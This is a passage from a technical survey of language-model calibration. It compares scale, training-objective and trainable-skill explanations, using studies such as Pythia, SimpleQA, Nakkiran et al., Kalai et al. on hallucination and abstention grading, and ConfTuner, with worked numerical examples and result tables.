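Almost all of this evidence concerns base models. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained with RLHF and found them badly calibrated. This didn't surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature setting, 2.5, largely corrected the problem on three different tests, which suggests that the models had kept most of the information needed for calibration. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration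 in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix. More recently, *BaseCal*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues, reported severe overconfidence in widely used post-trained models, while their base models often remained well calibrated. The trend that Kadavath and colleagues found in base models therefore may not hold for assistants.

### Pythia models near chance accuracy

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a test in which accuracy barely changed. They used Pythia, a family of eight open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences between them.

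On MMLU, every Pythia model scored only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily as model size increased. The larger models' confidence values also covered a narrower and lower range.

In an invented example, a small model has an average confidence of 45% and gets 26% of its answers right, while a large one has an average confidence of 30% and gets 27% right. If both are overconfident at every confidence level, the small model's ECE is 0.19 and the large one's is 0.03. Only one point of this 16-point improvement comes from higher accuracy, and the other 15 come from lower confidence. By contrast, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found that stated confidence hardly changed while accuracy rose towards it. In the Pythia models, however, confidence did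 change with size.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of their own capability, even when they still can't solve the problems. But a low ECE can't establish that, because a constant confidence of about 25% would also score almost perfectly on these questions, as Model A's constant 60% did on its own set. An AUROC that rose with size would have been stronger evidence of self-knowledge. The Pythia result rules out higher accuracy as the reason ECE fell, but it leaves open whether the larger models' confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones or was just lower on every question.

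In one of the study's other two tests, the models predicted the next token of ordinary text. All of them had an ECE below 0.1, and the largest was only slightly better calibrated than the smallest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text is so large and varied that a model can hardly become overconfident about common text. If so, base models avoid the problem that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers, which became overconfident by fitting nearly every training example. In the other test, the models had to produce the name of a person, place or thing in a Wikipedia sentence. Both accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size, so accuracy may explain part of the improvement in calibration.

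Longer training had much the same effect as more parameters. Zhu and colleagues followed a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through pretraining. Its accuracy on MMLU barely grew, but its calibration kept improving until the final checkpoint, where ECE rose again. They think this rise may be a sign of overfitting. When predicting ordinary text, the task it was trained on, the model reached a low ECE early in training and stayed there as its accuracy continued to rise.

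Zhu and colleagues repeated the size comparison with four more model families. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, but not always in the original LLaMA models. They take this as a sign that factors other than size can affect the trend.

### OpenAI's larger and smaller assistants

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests extended the comparison to assistants and the confidence they state in their answers. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI describes this as consistent with earlier work showing that larger models are better calibrated. All four models overstated their confidence.

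The choice of questions probably exaggerated that overconfidence. OpenAI required most questions to have drawn a false answer from GPT-4o or its predecessor GPT-3.5, and a model looks more overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong. If anything, this put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, so the selection doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini.

The larger models also answered more questions correctly, though, which might explain their better calibration. OpenAI published calibration curves but not the expected calibration error or the average confidence that would help separate the two effects.

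In OpenAI's test of repeated answers, o1-preview was again better calibrated than o1-mini. OpenAI describes one other comparison for this test, between GPT-4o and o1-mini, but those models differ in much more than size.

### Discrimination in chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used token confidence on five sets of multiple-choice questions to measure calibration and discrimination separately in 14 assistant models. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. More accurate models had confidence scores that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones (accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error (−0.21). The journal version (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025), which covers 15 models, reports the same two findings about accuracy.

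Fourteen models are too few to rule out a link between accuracy and calibration. A 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.21 runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models might be considerably better calibrated, or slightly worse. The models also came from different developers and were post-trained differently, which could hide a trend within each family.

The AUROC results can be compared within families:

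| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.82 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.67 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.62 |

AUROC rose with size in the Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families, though only slightly in Yi. It fell from Mistral 7B to the larger Mixtral, even though accuracy rose by 12 points. Llama 3 8B had almost the same accuracy and AUROC as Llama 2 70B, with about a ninth of the parameters. Across the 12 models of known size, the correlation between size and AUROC was 0.58. Plaut and colleagues suggest that extra parameters may raise AUROC only by making a model more capable.

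Plaut and colleagues also found that 20 labelled questions were enough to choose a useful threshold for abstaining. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two, using this threshold raised Llama 3 70B's average score from 0.35 to 0.47.

These results partly support the scale view. More capable chat models have better evidence about which of their answers are right, but the percentages they attach to those answers aren't reliably more accurate.

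### Recent evidence on the trend

*Calibration Is Not Enough (2026)* lists four earlier studies in which larger models tended to be better calibrated. Its own measures, which cover how confidence responds to changes in wording, improved only mildly with size, and inconsistently across models and types of confidence. According to the paper, these results don't contradict the earlier studies, because those often considered only one type of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues also distinguish between types of confidence. They found that the calibration of base models' sampled confidence didn't improve with capability, but they accept that the probabilities base models put on multiple-choice answers can become better calibrated with size.

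The trend can also reverse when accuracy is equal. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models (2026)* compared three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on questions where all three gave the same answer, and their Brier scores got worse with size.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models (2025)* found that calibration improved steadily with scale in base models, but it studied the text they generate, not their answers to questions. It compares a model's average uncertainty at each step as it writes with how poorly, on average, it predicts the next token of human text. The two averages match in a calibrated model. The models' uncertainty was much too high, and the gap widened as the text got longer.

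This calibration error shrank predictably with scale, but very slowly. The paper illustrates the rate with an error proportional to scale raised to the power −0.10. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in scale removes about 37% of the error, and removing 90% would take a ten-billion-fold increase.

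## The case that calibration comes from the training objective

On the training-objective view, calibration depends on the loss that training minimizes, regardless of the model's size. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple argued in November 2025 that pretraining calibrates a base model's confidence, as measured by sampling its answers. They described this as a by-product, since the cross-entropy loss doesn't measure confidence in whole answers. If they are right, even small base models are calibrated before post-training, and post-training explains much of the overconfidence in assistants.

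### Why a proper loss is not enough

The usual argument is that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model that minimizes it should be calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, point out that this argument only covers a model with the lowest loss of all possible models. No real model achieves this, and among the models that training can reach, the one with the lowest loss may be badly calibrated.

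Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. Half of the cases are negative and spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half are positive and spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability that a case is positive is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, where the groups overlap, and 100% above 1. An S-shaped curve can't follow those steps. Just below 1, the best-fitting curve gives a probability of about 80% when the true probability is 50%. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss than the curve.

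Błasiok and colleagues replace the requirement of the lowest possible loss with a weaker condition, which later work calls local loss optimality. A model meets this condition if its loss can't be lowered by a simple rule that adjusts each probability based only on its value, such as changing every 70% to 60%.

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its stated confidences with other numbers would lower a proper loss. If a model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70%, replacing 70% with another number can't lower the loss. If it is right on only 60% of them, changing 70% to 60% does lower it. This is why the view that calibration comes from the training objective doesn't require scale. A weak model may be far from the lowest possible loss because it lacks knowledge, and still have nothing to gain from adjusting its confidence.

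Real models are only roughly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. For squared loss (the Brier score), it states that

(calibration error)² ≤ possible reduction in loss ≤ 2 × (calibration error).

Calibration error here is a smoothed measure related to SmoothECE, and the adjustments must also be smooth. Take a model that always gives 70% and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.10. Changing every 70% to 60% reduces its squared loss from 0.25 to 0.24, a gain of 0.01, which is exactly the lower limit. Błasiok and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy. The condition is demanding because an error of ten percentage points may raise a model's loss by only 0.01, so training must achieve quite small gains before it guarantees good calibration.

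Logistic regression fails because it can't represent the adjustments that would help. A deep network can, since a few extra layers are enough to turn one probability into another. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that ordinary training would find such an easy improvement before it ended, but they call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

The condition also has to hold for new examples, not only for the training data. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why earlier image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, were overconfident. Language models train on so much text that their loss is nearly the same on training text and new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue because the error rate is still falling. On this account,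 the large image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident because they trained for a long time on little data, not because of their size in itself.

### From probabilities to written answers

An image classifier outputs a probability for each category, but a language model outputs probabilities only for the next token, so it gives no single number for its confidence that the answer to a question is, say, Jefferson. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore had to show how training on tokens could calibrate confidence in the meaning of an answer.

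Suppose that on some set of questions, 70% of a base model's sampled answers have the same meaning, but this most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by about 0.64 and rescale all its probabilities to add up to 1. The most common answer would then have a probability of 60%. The loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6) when that answer is right and fall by ln(0.4/0.3) when it is wrong, so the average change would be

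0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model should not leave such an easy gain unused.

The difficulty is that the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting before it reaches the answer. Return to the question about the third president, with some invented numbers:

| First word | Original probability | Chance that the reply ends up as Jefferson | Adjusted probability |
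| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Thomas" | 50% | 100% | 43% |
| "It" | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| "James" | 10% | 0% | 13% |

Before the adjustment, Jefferson's total probability is 50% plus half of 40%, or 70%. To lower it to 60%, the model has to start with "Thomas" less often and with the other two words more often. After "It was", it also has to cut the chance of continuing with Jefferson from 50% to 39%. In general, the adjustment is

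new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (m − 1) × g],

where m is the multiplier (0.64 here) and g is the chance that the reply will end up with the most common meaning if the model writes this token next.

The model therefore has to be able to predict, before it writes anything, that about 70% of its own answers would be Jefferson, because this share determines the multiplier. It also has to predict how likely each possible token is to lead to Jefferson. Both predictions concern only the model's own answers, so neither requires information about whether Jefferson is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a base model to be calibrated when, and only when, it can easily make these predictions.

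Only part of this argument is proved. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any way of grouping answers, sampled confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They also proved that a model with access to g could make the adjustment with a small addition to its network. But a network that can represent an adjustment won't necessarily learn it, so the argument assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. A 2024 theorem by some of the same researchers supports a weaker version of this assumption. If a small network can represent an adjustment, then making it would lower the loss by only a little for the best model in a family of slightly larger networks, but real training may not find that model.

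The argument also assumes that the model has no easy way to reduce its loss on any one kind of question. Low loss across all pretraining text isn't enough, because it could hide overconfidence in trivia and underconfidence in arithmetic. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this assumption plausible if the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data and the model can easily recognise what kind they are.

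The argument also covers only confidence in the most common answer. Calibrating the probability of every possible answer would require far more adjustments than a model could learn from a realistic amount of data.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA. For each question, they sampled 50 replies from the model and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group had the correct answer.

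They asked for replies in three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, and a chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Every prompt included five solved examples in the same style. These may have contributed to the good results, since Kadavath and colleagues found that solved examples improved calibration. But base models and assistants both received them, so they don't easily explain differences between the two.

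The theory's first prediction is that base models are calibrated when they answer without reasoning. Nearly all of them were, on all four datasets, including models with under a billion parameters. SimpleQA is a particularly demanding test for small models because they can answer few of its questions correctly. To be calibrated on it, a model has to give mostly different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, even though each reply may sound certain.

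Calibration was also about equally good for short phrases and full sentences. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the wording of their example sentences so that a model could express one answer in many ways. If pretraining only calibrated the probabilities of particular strings of text, this variety should have made calibration worse.

They also tested the mechanism more directly. If a base model can easily predict its own answers, a little extra training should enable it to state them immediately. They added a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged, to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to reproduce the spread of final answers, right or wrong, that the original model had given in its 50 replies to GSM8K questions. With three reply styles for each model size, this made fifteen comparisons.

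The model was well calibrated where the adapter matched its answers closely, and less so where it didn't. This is useful evidence because the adapter test never uses the correct answers, so it predicts calibration without any information about the model's accuracy. But all fifteen comparisons come from one dataset and one model family. Nearly all the poor matches were also chain-of-thought replies, so the correlation may mostly reflect one large difference between those replies and the others.

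The exception was the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, when it answered in full sentences. Its adapter had trouble predicting the model's answers, and the model was poorly calibrated. This case is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the others, because we would have expected good calibration from the reply style alone. Scale may still matter, since a model might need to be a certain size before it can predict its own answers in a more complicated format.

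### Chain of thought

The theory predicts that chain of thought can make even a base model miscalibrated. When a model works through a hard mathematics problem, it usually can't predict its final answer until it has finished reasoning, so it lacks the information it would need to adjust its confidence from the first token onwards. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that this is also why chain of thought is useful, since it lets a model reach answers it could not have produced immediately.

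In their tests, base models were calibrated on both mathematics datasets when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned first. This is partly because the sampled confidence in an answer is the share of attempts that give it. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the right answer, the confidence in that answer is 60%. On GSM8K, however, the most common answer was almost always right, even when many attempts gave other answers. Assistants that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

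This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, but it also limits the view that calibration comes from the training objective. The base model has the same parameters and training in both cases, and only the style of its reply changes. Training on cross-entropy therefore isn't enough to produce calibrated answers.

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons before it answers, yet how often it gave an answer on SimpleQA roughly matched how often that answer was right. Nakkiran and colleagues used chain of thought only for mathematics, so their tests can't show whether factual questions are different. A model may be able to predict its answer to a factual question before it reasons, in which case the mechanism would still apply, but nobody has shown this for o1-preview.

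### How post-training changes confidence

The theory's remaining prediction, about models trained on objectives other than cross-entropy, is weaker than the other two because a well-calibrated assistant would not refute the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many assistants were miscalibrated and that these were usually overconfident.

Assistants from different developers differ in many ways, so the team also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model and two that another group had trained from it, first by fine-tuning on example responses (SFT) and then with DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because pretraining and SFT both use cross-entropy and DPO doesn't apply it to the model's answers. But this is only one series of models, and the DPO version had also had more training.

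Researchers noticed the effect of post-training on calibration before there was a theory of it. Kadavath and colleagues reported it in RLHF models in 2022. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) recount in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also described poor calibration after training on human preferences.

More recent models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of open models on MMLU, each a base model and the assistant made from it. The paper measured token confidence and calculated ECE over all four options of each question, not only the chosen one. It also tested each assistant without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's.

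| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant with template | ECE, base | ECE, assistant without template | ECE, assistant with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
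| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the worse calibration. On average, post-training added 13 points to expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat template added nearly 3 more. Without the template, ECE rose by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B but by 32 points in Gemma 3 4B.

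In the same table, size made little difference to ECE in the Llama and Qwen base pairs, and the larger Gemma base model was worse calibrated than the smaller one. Among the assistants, the larger model had a clearly lower ECE in all three families. Someone who tested only assistants would conclude that calibration improves with size, even though these base models show no such trend.

Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the assistants the same answers, either as their own replies or as messages from the user, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers shown as the assistant's own, depending on how they measured confidence.

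These six comparisons can't separate the effects of SFT, RLHF and other methods, because each assistant had gone through several training stages. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come closer to isolating the objective's effect in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data using SFT, DPO or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. SFT reduced average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 across seven sets of questions. DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable overall.

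Since the data were the same, the difference must come from the training method. But the training data covered all seven tasks and included examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were right. The improvement from SFT is therefore partly due to practice in estimating confidence on the kinds of questions used in the test. The result supports both the view that calibration is a separate skill and the view that it comes from the training objective.

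### Why rewards and preferences produce overconfidence

Reinforcement learning affects confidence differently from cross-entropy. Suppose a model can't tell ten questions apart, and the right answer is A for six of them and B for four. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%. A reward for right answers is highest when the model always answers A, which gets six questions right. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% would get only 5.2 right on average. The reward therefore favours a model with a sampled confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

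Xie and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning pushes a model towards near certainty. The usual methods raise the probability of tokens that lead to higher rewards than average. They limit how much a single update can change the model, but a small advantage grows with every update until the favoured answer is almost certain. In the assistants they tested, confidence tended to be near 0 or near 1, with a sharp jump between the two. Ranking answers by confidence was still informative, with an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that changing the temperature could largely repair an RLHF model's calibration.

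DPO needs a different explanation, because its loss is mathematically a form of cross-entropy:

loss = −log σ(β × log[r(preferred) / r(rejected)]).

Here r is the probability the model gives to a response divided by the probability it gave before DPO, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant. Xie and colleagues point out that the probability in this loss is the chance that people prefer one response to another. The loss does not require the model to produce a response as often as it is correct. It falls as r for the preferred response rises relative to r for the other, even if the model becomes overconfident.

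If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a preference-trained model may produce the preferred one much more than 70% of the time, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct. The preference-trained models they studied had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 14% and 20% before they applied their own fix.

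Developers' choice of benchmarks may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only help a model's score, so a developer who trains for high scores also trains the model to guess. Developers choose what to reward, and a different reward could change this behavior.

SFT is a harder case for the objective view than the Mistral comparison suggests. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning and the use of synthetic data were main causes of miscalibration, although instruction tuning normally uses cross-entropy. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and a small fine-tuning set is easy to overfit, as image classifiers overfit their training sets. But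 if so, knowing that a model was trained on cross-entropy isn't enough to predict its calibration, because the amount and kind of data also matter.

### Other kinds of confidence and unfamiliar questions

The main results of Nakkiran and colleagues concern sampled confidence. They leave open whether some kinds of training also calibrate stated confidence.

Pretraining doesn't appear to calibrate the confidence that models state in their answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six base models to state the percentage chance that each option of an MMLU question was correct. ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for the same models' token confidence. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that always stated 100% would have had an ECE of 0.75. The assistants did worse, at 0.41 to 0.71 with the chat template. Cross-entropy trains a base model to predict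 which percentage is likely to come next in a text like the prompt, and that percentage needn't be related to how often the model is right. The view that calibration comes from the training objective therefore explains little about the kind of confidence that ordinary users see.

The theory is also limited to familiar kinds of question. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only four datasets and expect some others, such as TruthfulQA, to behave differently. TruthfulQA contains common misconceptions that people often repeat in writing, so a model that accurately predicts human text will put high probability on false answers. Its confidence would match how often people write each answer rather than how often the answer is true.

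Kadavath and colleagues, however, found their largest base model well calibrated on TruthfulQA. They used multiple-choice questions and token confidence, so this doesn't contradict the theory, which allows for miscalibration there but doesn't require it. But it shows how hard the theory is to test outside its main setting. If a base model is miscalibrated on a new dataset, the theory's defenders can reply that the questions were too unlike the pretraining data, and there is no agreed way to measure this in advance. The adapter test doesn't help, because it measures whether a model can predict its own answers, and a model could accurately predict that it will repeat a misconception.

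## The case that calibration is a separate skill that can be trained

On the view that calibration is a separate skill, a model can learn to judge how reliable its answers are without learning to get more of them right. Pretraining calibrates some kinds of confidence, but apparently not the percentages that models state, and training on rewards often makes calibration worse. If this view is right, developers can fix both problems by training calibration directly, in small models as well as large ones.

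In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that models state falsehoods confidently because training and testing reward guessing. OpenAI's September 2025 blog post about the paper, which has the same title, goes further and suggests that it may be easier for small models to recognize their limits. Asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can say "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. The post also cites the paper for the claim that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

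### What "calibrated" means in this claim

The measure of calibration in the paper, δ, is much weaker than expected calibration error (ECE), because it checks a model's probabilities at only one cut-off. Kalai and colleagues often use birthdays as an example. A question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, which puts the cut-off at 1/364. If we call a date "favoured" when the model gives it a probability above 1/364, then

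δ = | share of the model's answers that are favoured dates − share of right answers that are favoured dates |.

Suppose a model favours one date per person. It gives that date a probability of 90% for half the people and 30% for the other half, and the date is right 60% of the time in both groups. Favoured dates make up 60% of the model's answers on average, and 60% of the right answers, so δ is 0. But the model is 30 points overconfident in the first group and 30 points underconfident in the second, so its ECE is 0.30.

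A model with no information about the correct date also passes. If it gives all 365 dates the same probability, no date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a uniform distribution needs no knowledge of the language. This model would even pass a stricter test, because it gives each date a confidence of 1/365 and each date is correct about that often, although its answers are wrong 364 times out of 365.

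The paper's closest argument about computation concerns encrypted messages. A model asked to decrypt a message without the key can be calibrated in this weak sense by guessing at random, which takes almost no computation, but it would have to break the encryption to answer correctly. Calibration clearly takes less computation than accuracy here, but only because the model has the same tiny confidence in every answer, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

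The Māori example has the same limitation. It compares a model that knows nothing about a subject with one that knows a little, but small models know a little about most subjects. To be useful, a small model has to tell which questions it can answer, and neither example shows that this takes little computation.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that calibration leads to some errors in base models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model that has learned the data well but not perfectly will guess such dates about as often as its probabilities imply. The model can avoid these errors by abstaining, and the paper proposes rewarding it for doing so.

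### Rewarding a model for abstaining

OpenAI illustrates the difference abstention makes with two of its models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Two models with almost the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they avoid questions they can't answer. OpenAI doesn't explain how their training differed, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference in errors. It also doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense, since neither model gave a probability.

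Ordinary grading would put o4-mini first. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. They propose stating in each question a confidence threshold, t, that the model should meet before it answers. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

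This penalty makes answering worthwhile only above the threshold. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake.) A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%, and a threshold of 0 gives ordinary grading, with no penalty for guessing.

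Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Testers can check this by comparing how often the model gives right and wrong answers at different thresholds. The model never has to state a percentage, and it doesn't matter how many ways there are to phrase an answer.

At a threshold of 75%, the SimpleQA results above would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −56 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −201. A model that always abstained would score 0 and beat both. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two models weren't told about a penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been. But it shows that a model has to adjust how often it abstains to the size of the penalty for an error, rather than just have a general tendency to abstain.

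Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for grading models and don't train one with it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a training reward, but their first attempt failed. They picked a random threshold for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. It abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at the strictest threshold. Wu and colleagues think the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy. They got much better results when they trained the model to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards.

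### Correcting confidence after training

The simplest methods don't train the language model. One is temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's temperature T. With two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 2 takes their square root. A confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

Platt scaling adds a shift. It takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by one constant and adds another:

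new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, Platt scaling is the same as a temperature of 2. Setting b to −0.69 also halves the resulting odds, so 3 to 1 becomes 1.5 to 1.

| Original confidence | Temperature of 2 | Platt scaling (a = 0.5, b = −0.69) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |

If a model is right 60%, 50% and 33% of the time at these three levels of confidence, this Platt correction calibrates it perfectly. Temperature scaling cannot, because with two options it always leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged.

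A developer chooses the constants by finding the values that give the lowest loss or calibration error on a set of graded answers. The set can be fairly small because there are only one or two constants to fit. Platt scaling needs only a confidence value for each answer, so it also works for models whose internal scores are not public.

These corrections can't add information, though. If a model states 95% for nearly every answer, as many small assistants do, Platt scaling can only replace 95% with a more accurate number, and users still can't tell which answers to check. Fixing this requires the model itself to give different confidence values for different answers.

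### Training on graded answers

One way to train a model to be calibrated is to fine-tune it on its own answers, labeled right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues similarly trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues used the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions as the target. If a model gets 30% of three-digit multiplications right, for example, it learns to state 30% on all of them. Li and colleagues object that this treats every question in a group as equally hard. A model trained this way could be well calibrated on multiplication without its stated confidence indicating which answers are wrong.

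According to Wu and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to assess their own answers when asked about uncertainty, and to decline to answer when uncertainty was high. The models therefore assess an answer in a separate step after producing it.

ConfTuner doesn't need a target percentage. The model answers a question, writes "Confidence:" and then chooses a number from 0 to 100. Before it chooses, it has a probability for each of the 101 numbers. The training loss, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score, is the average squared error over all of them:

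loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "30". If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09, or about 0.67. If the answer is right, the loss is about 0.11. If answers like this one are right a third of the time, always writing "90" gives an average loss of 0.54, while always writing "33" gives 0.22. Li and colleagues prove that, as with the ordinary Brier score, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest to the true chance of being right. The model can therefore learn suitable percentages just from whether its answers are marked right or wrong.

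Li and colleagues' method needs little data. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates confidence from repeated answers, used 90,000 questions with 100 answers each.

They tested three open assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the results for stated confidence on other HotpotQA questions:

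| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

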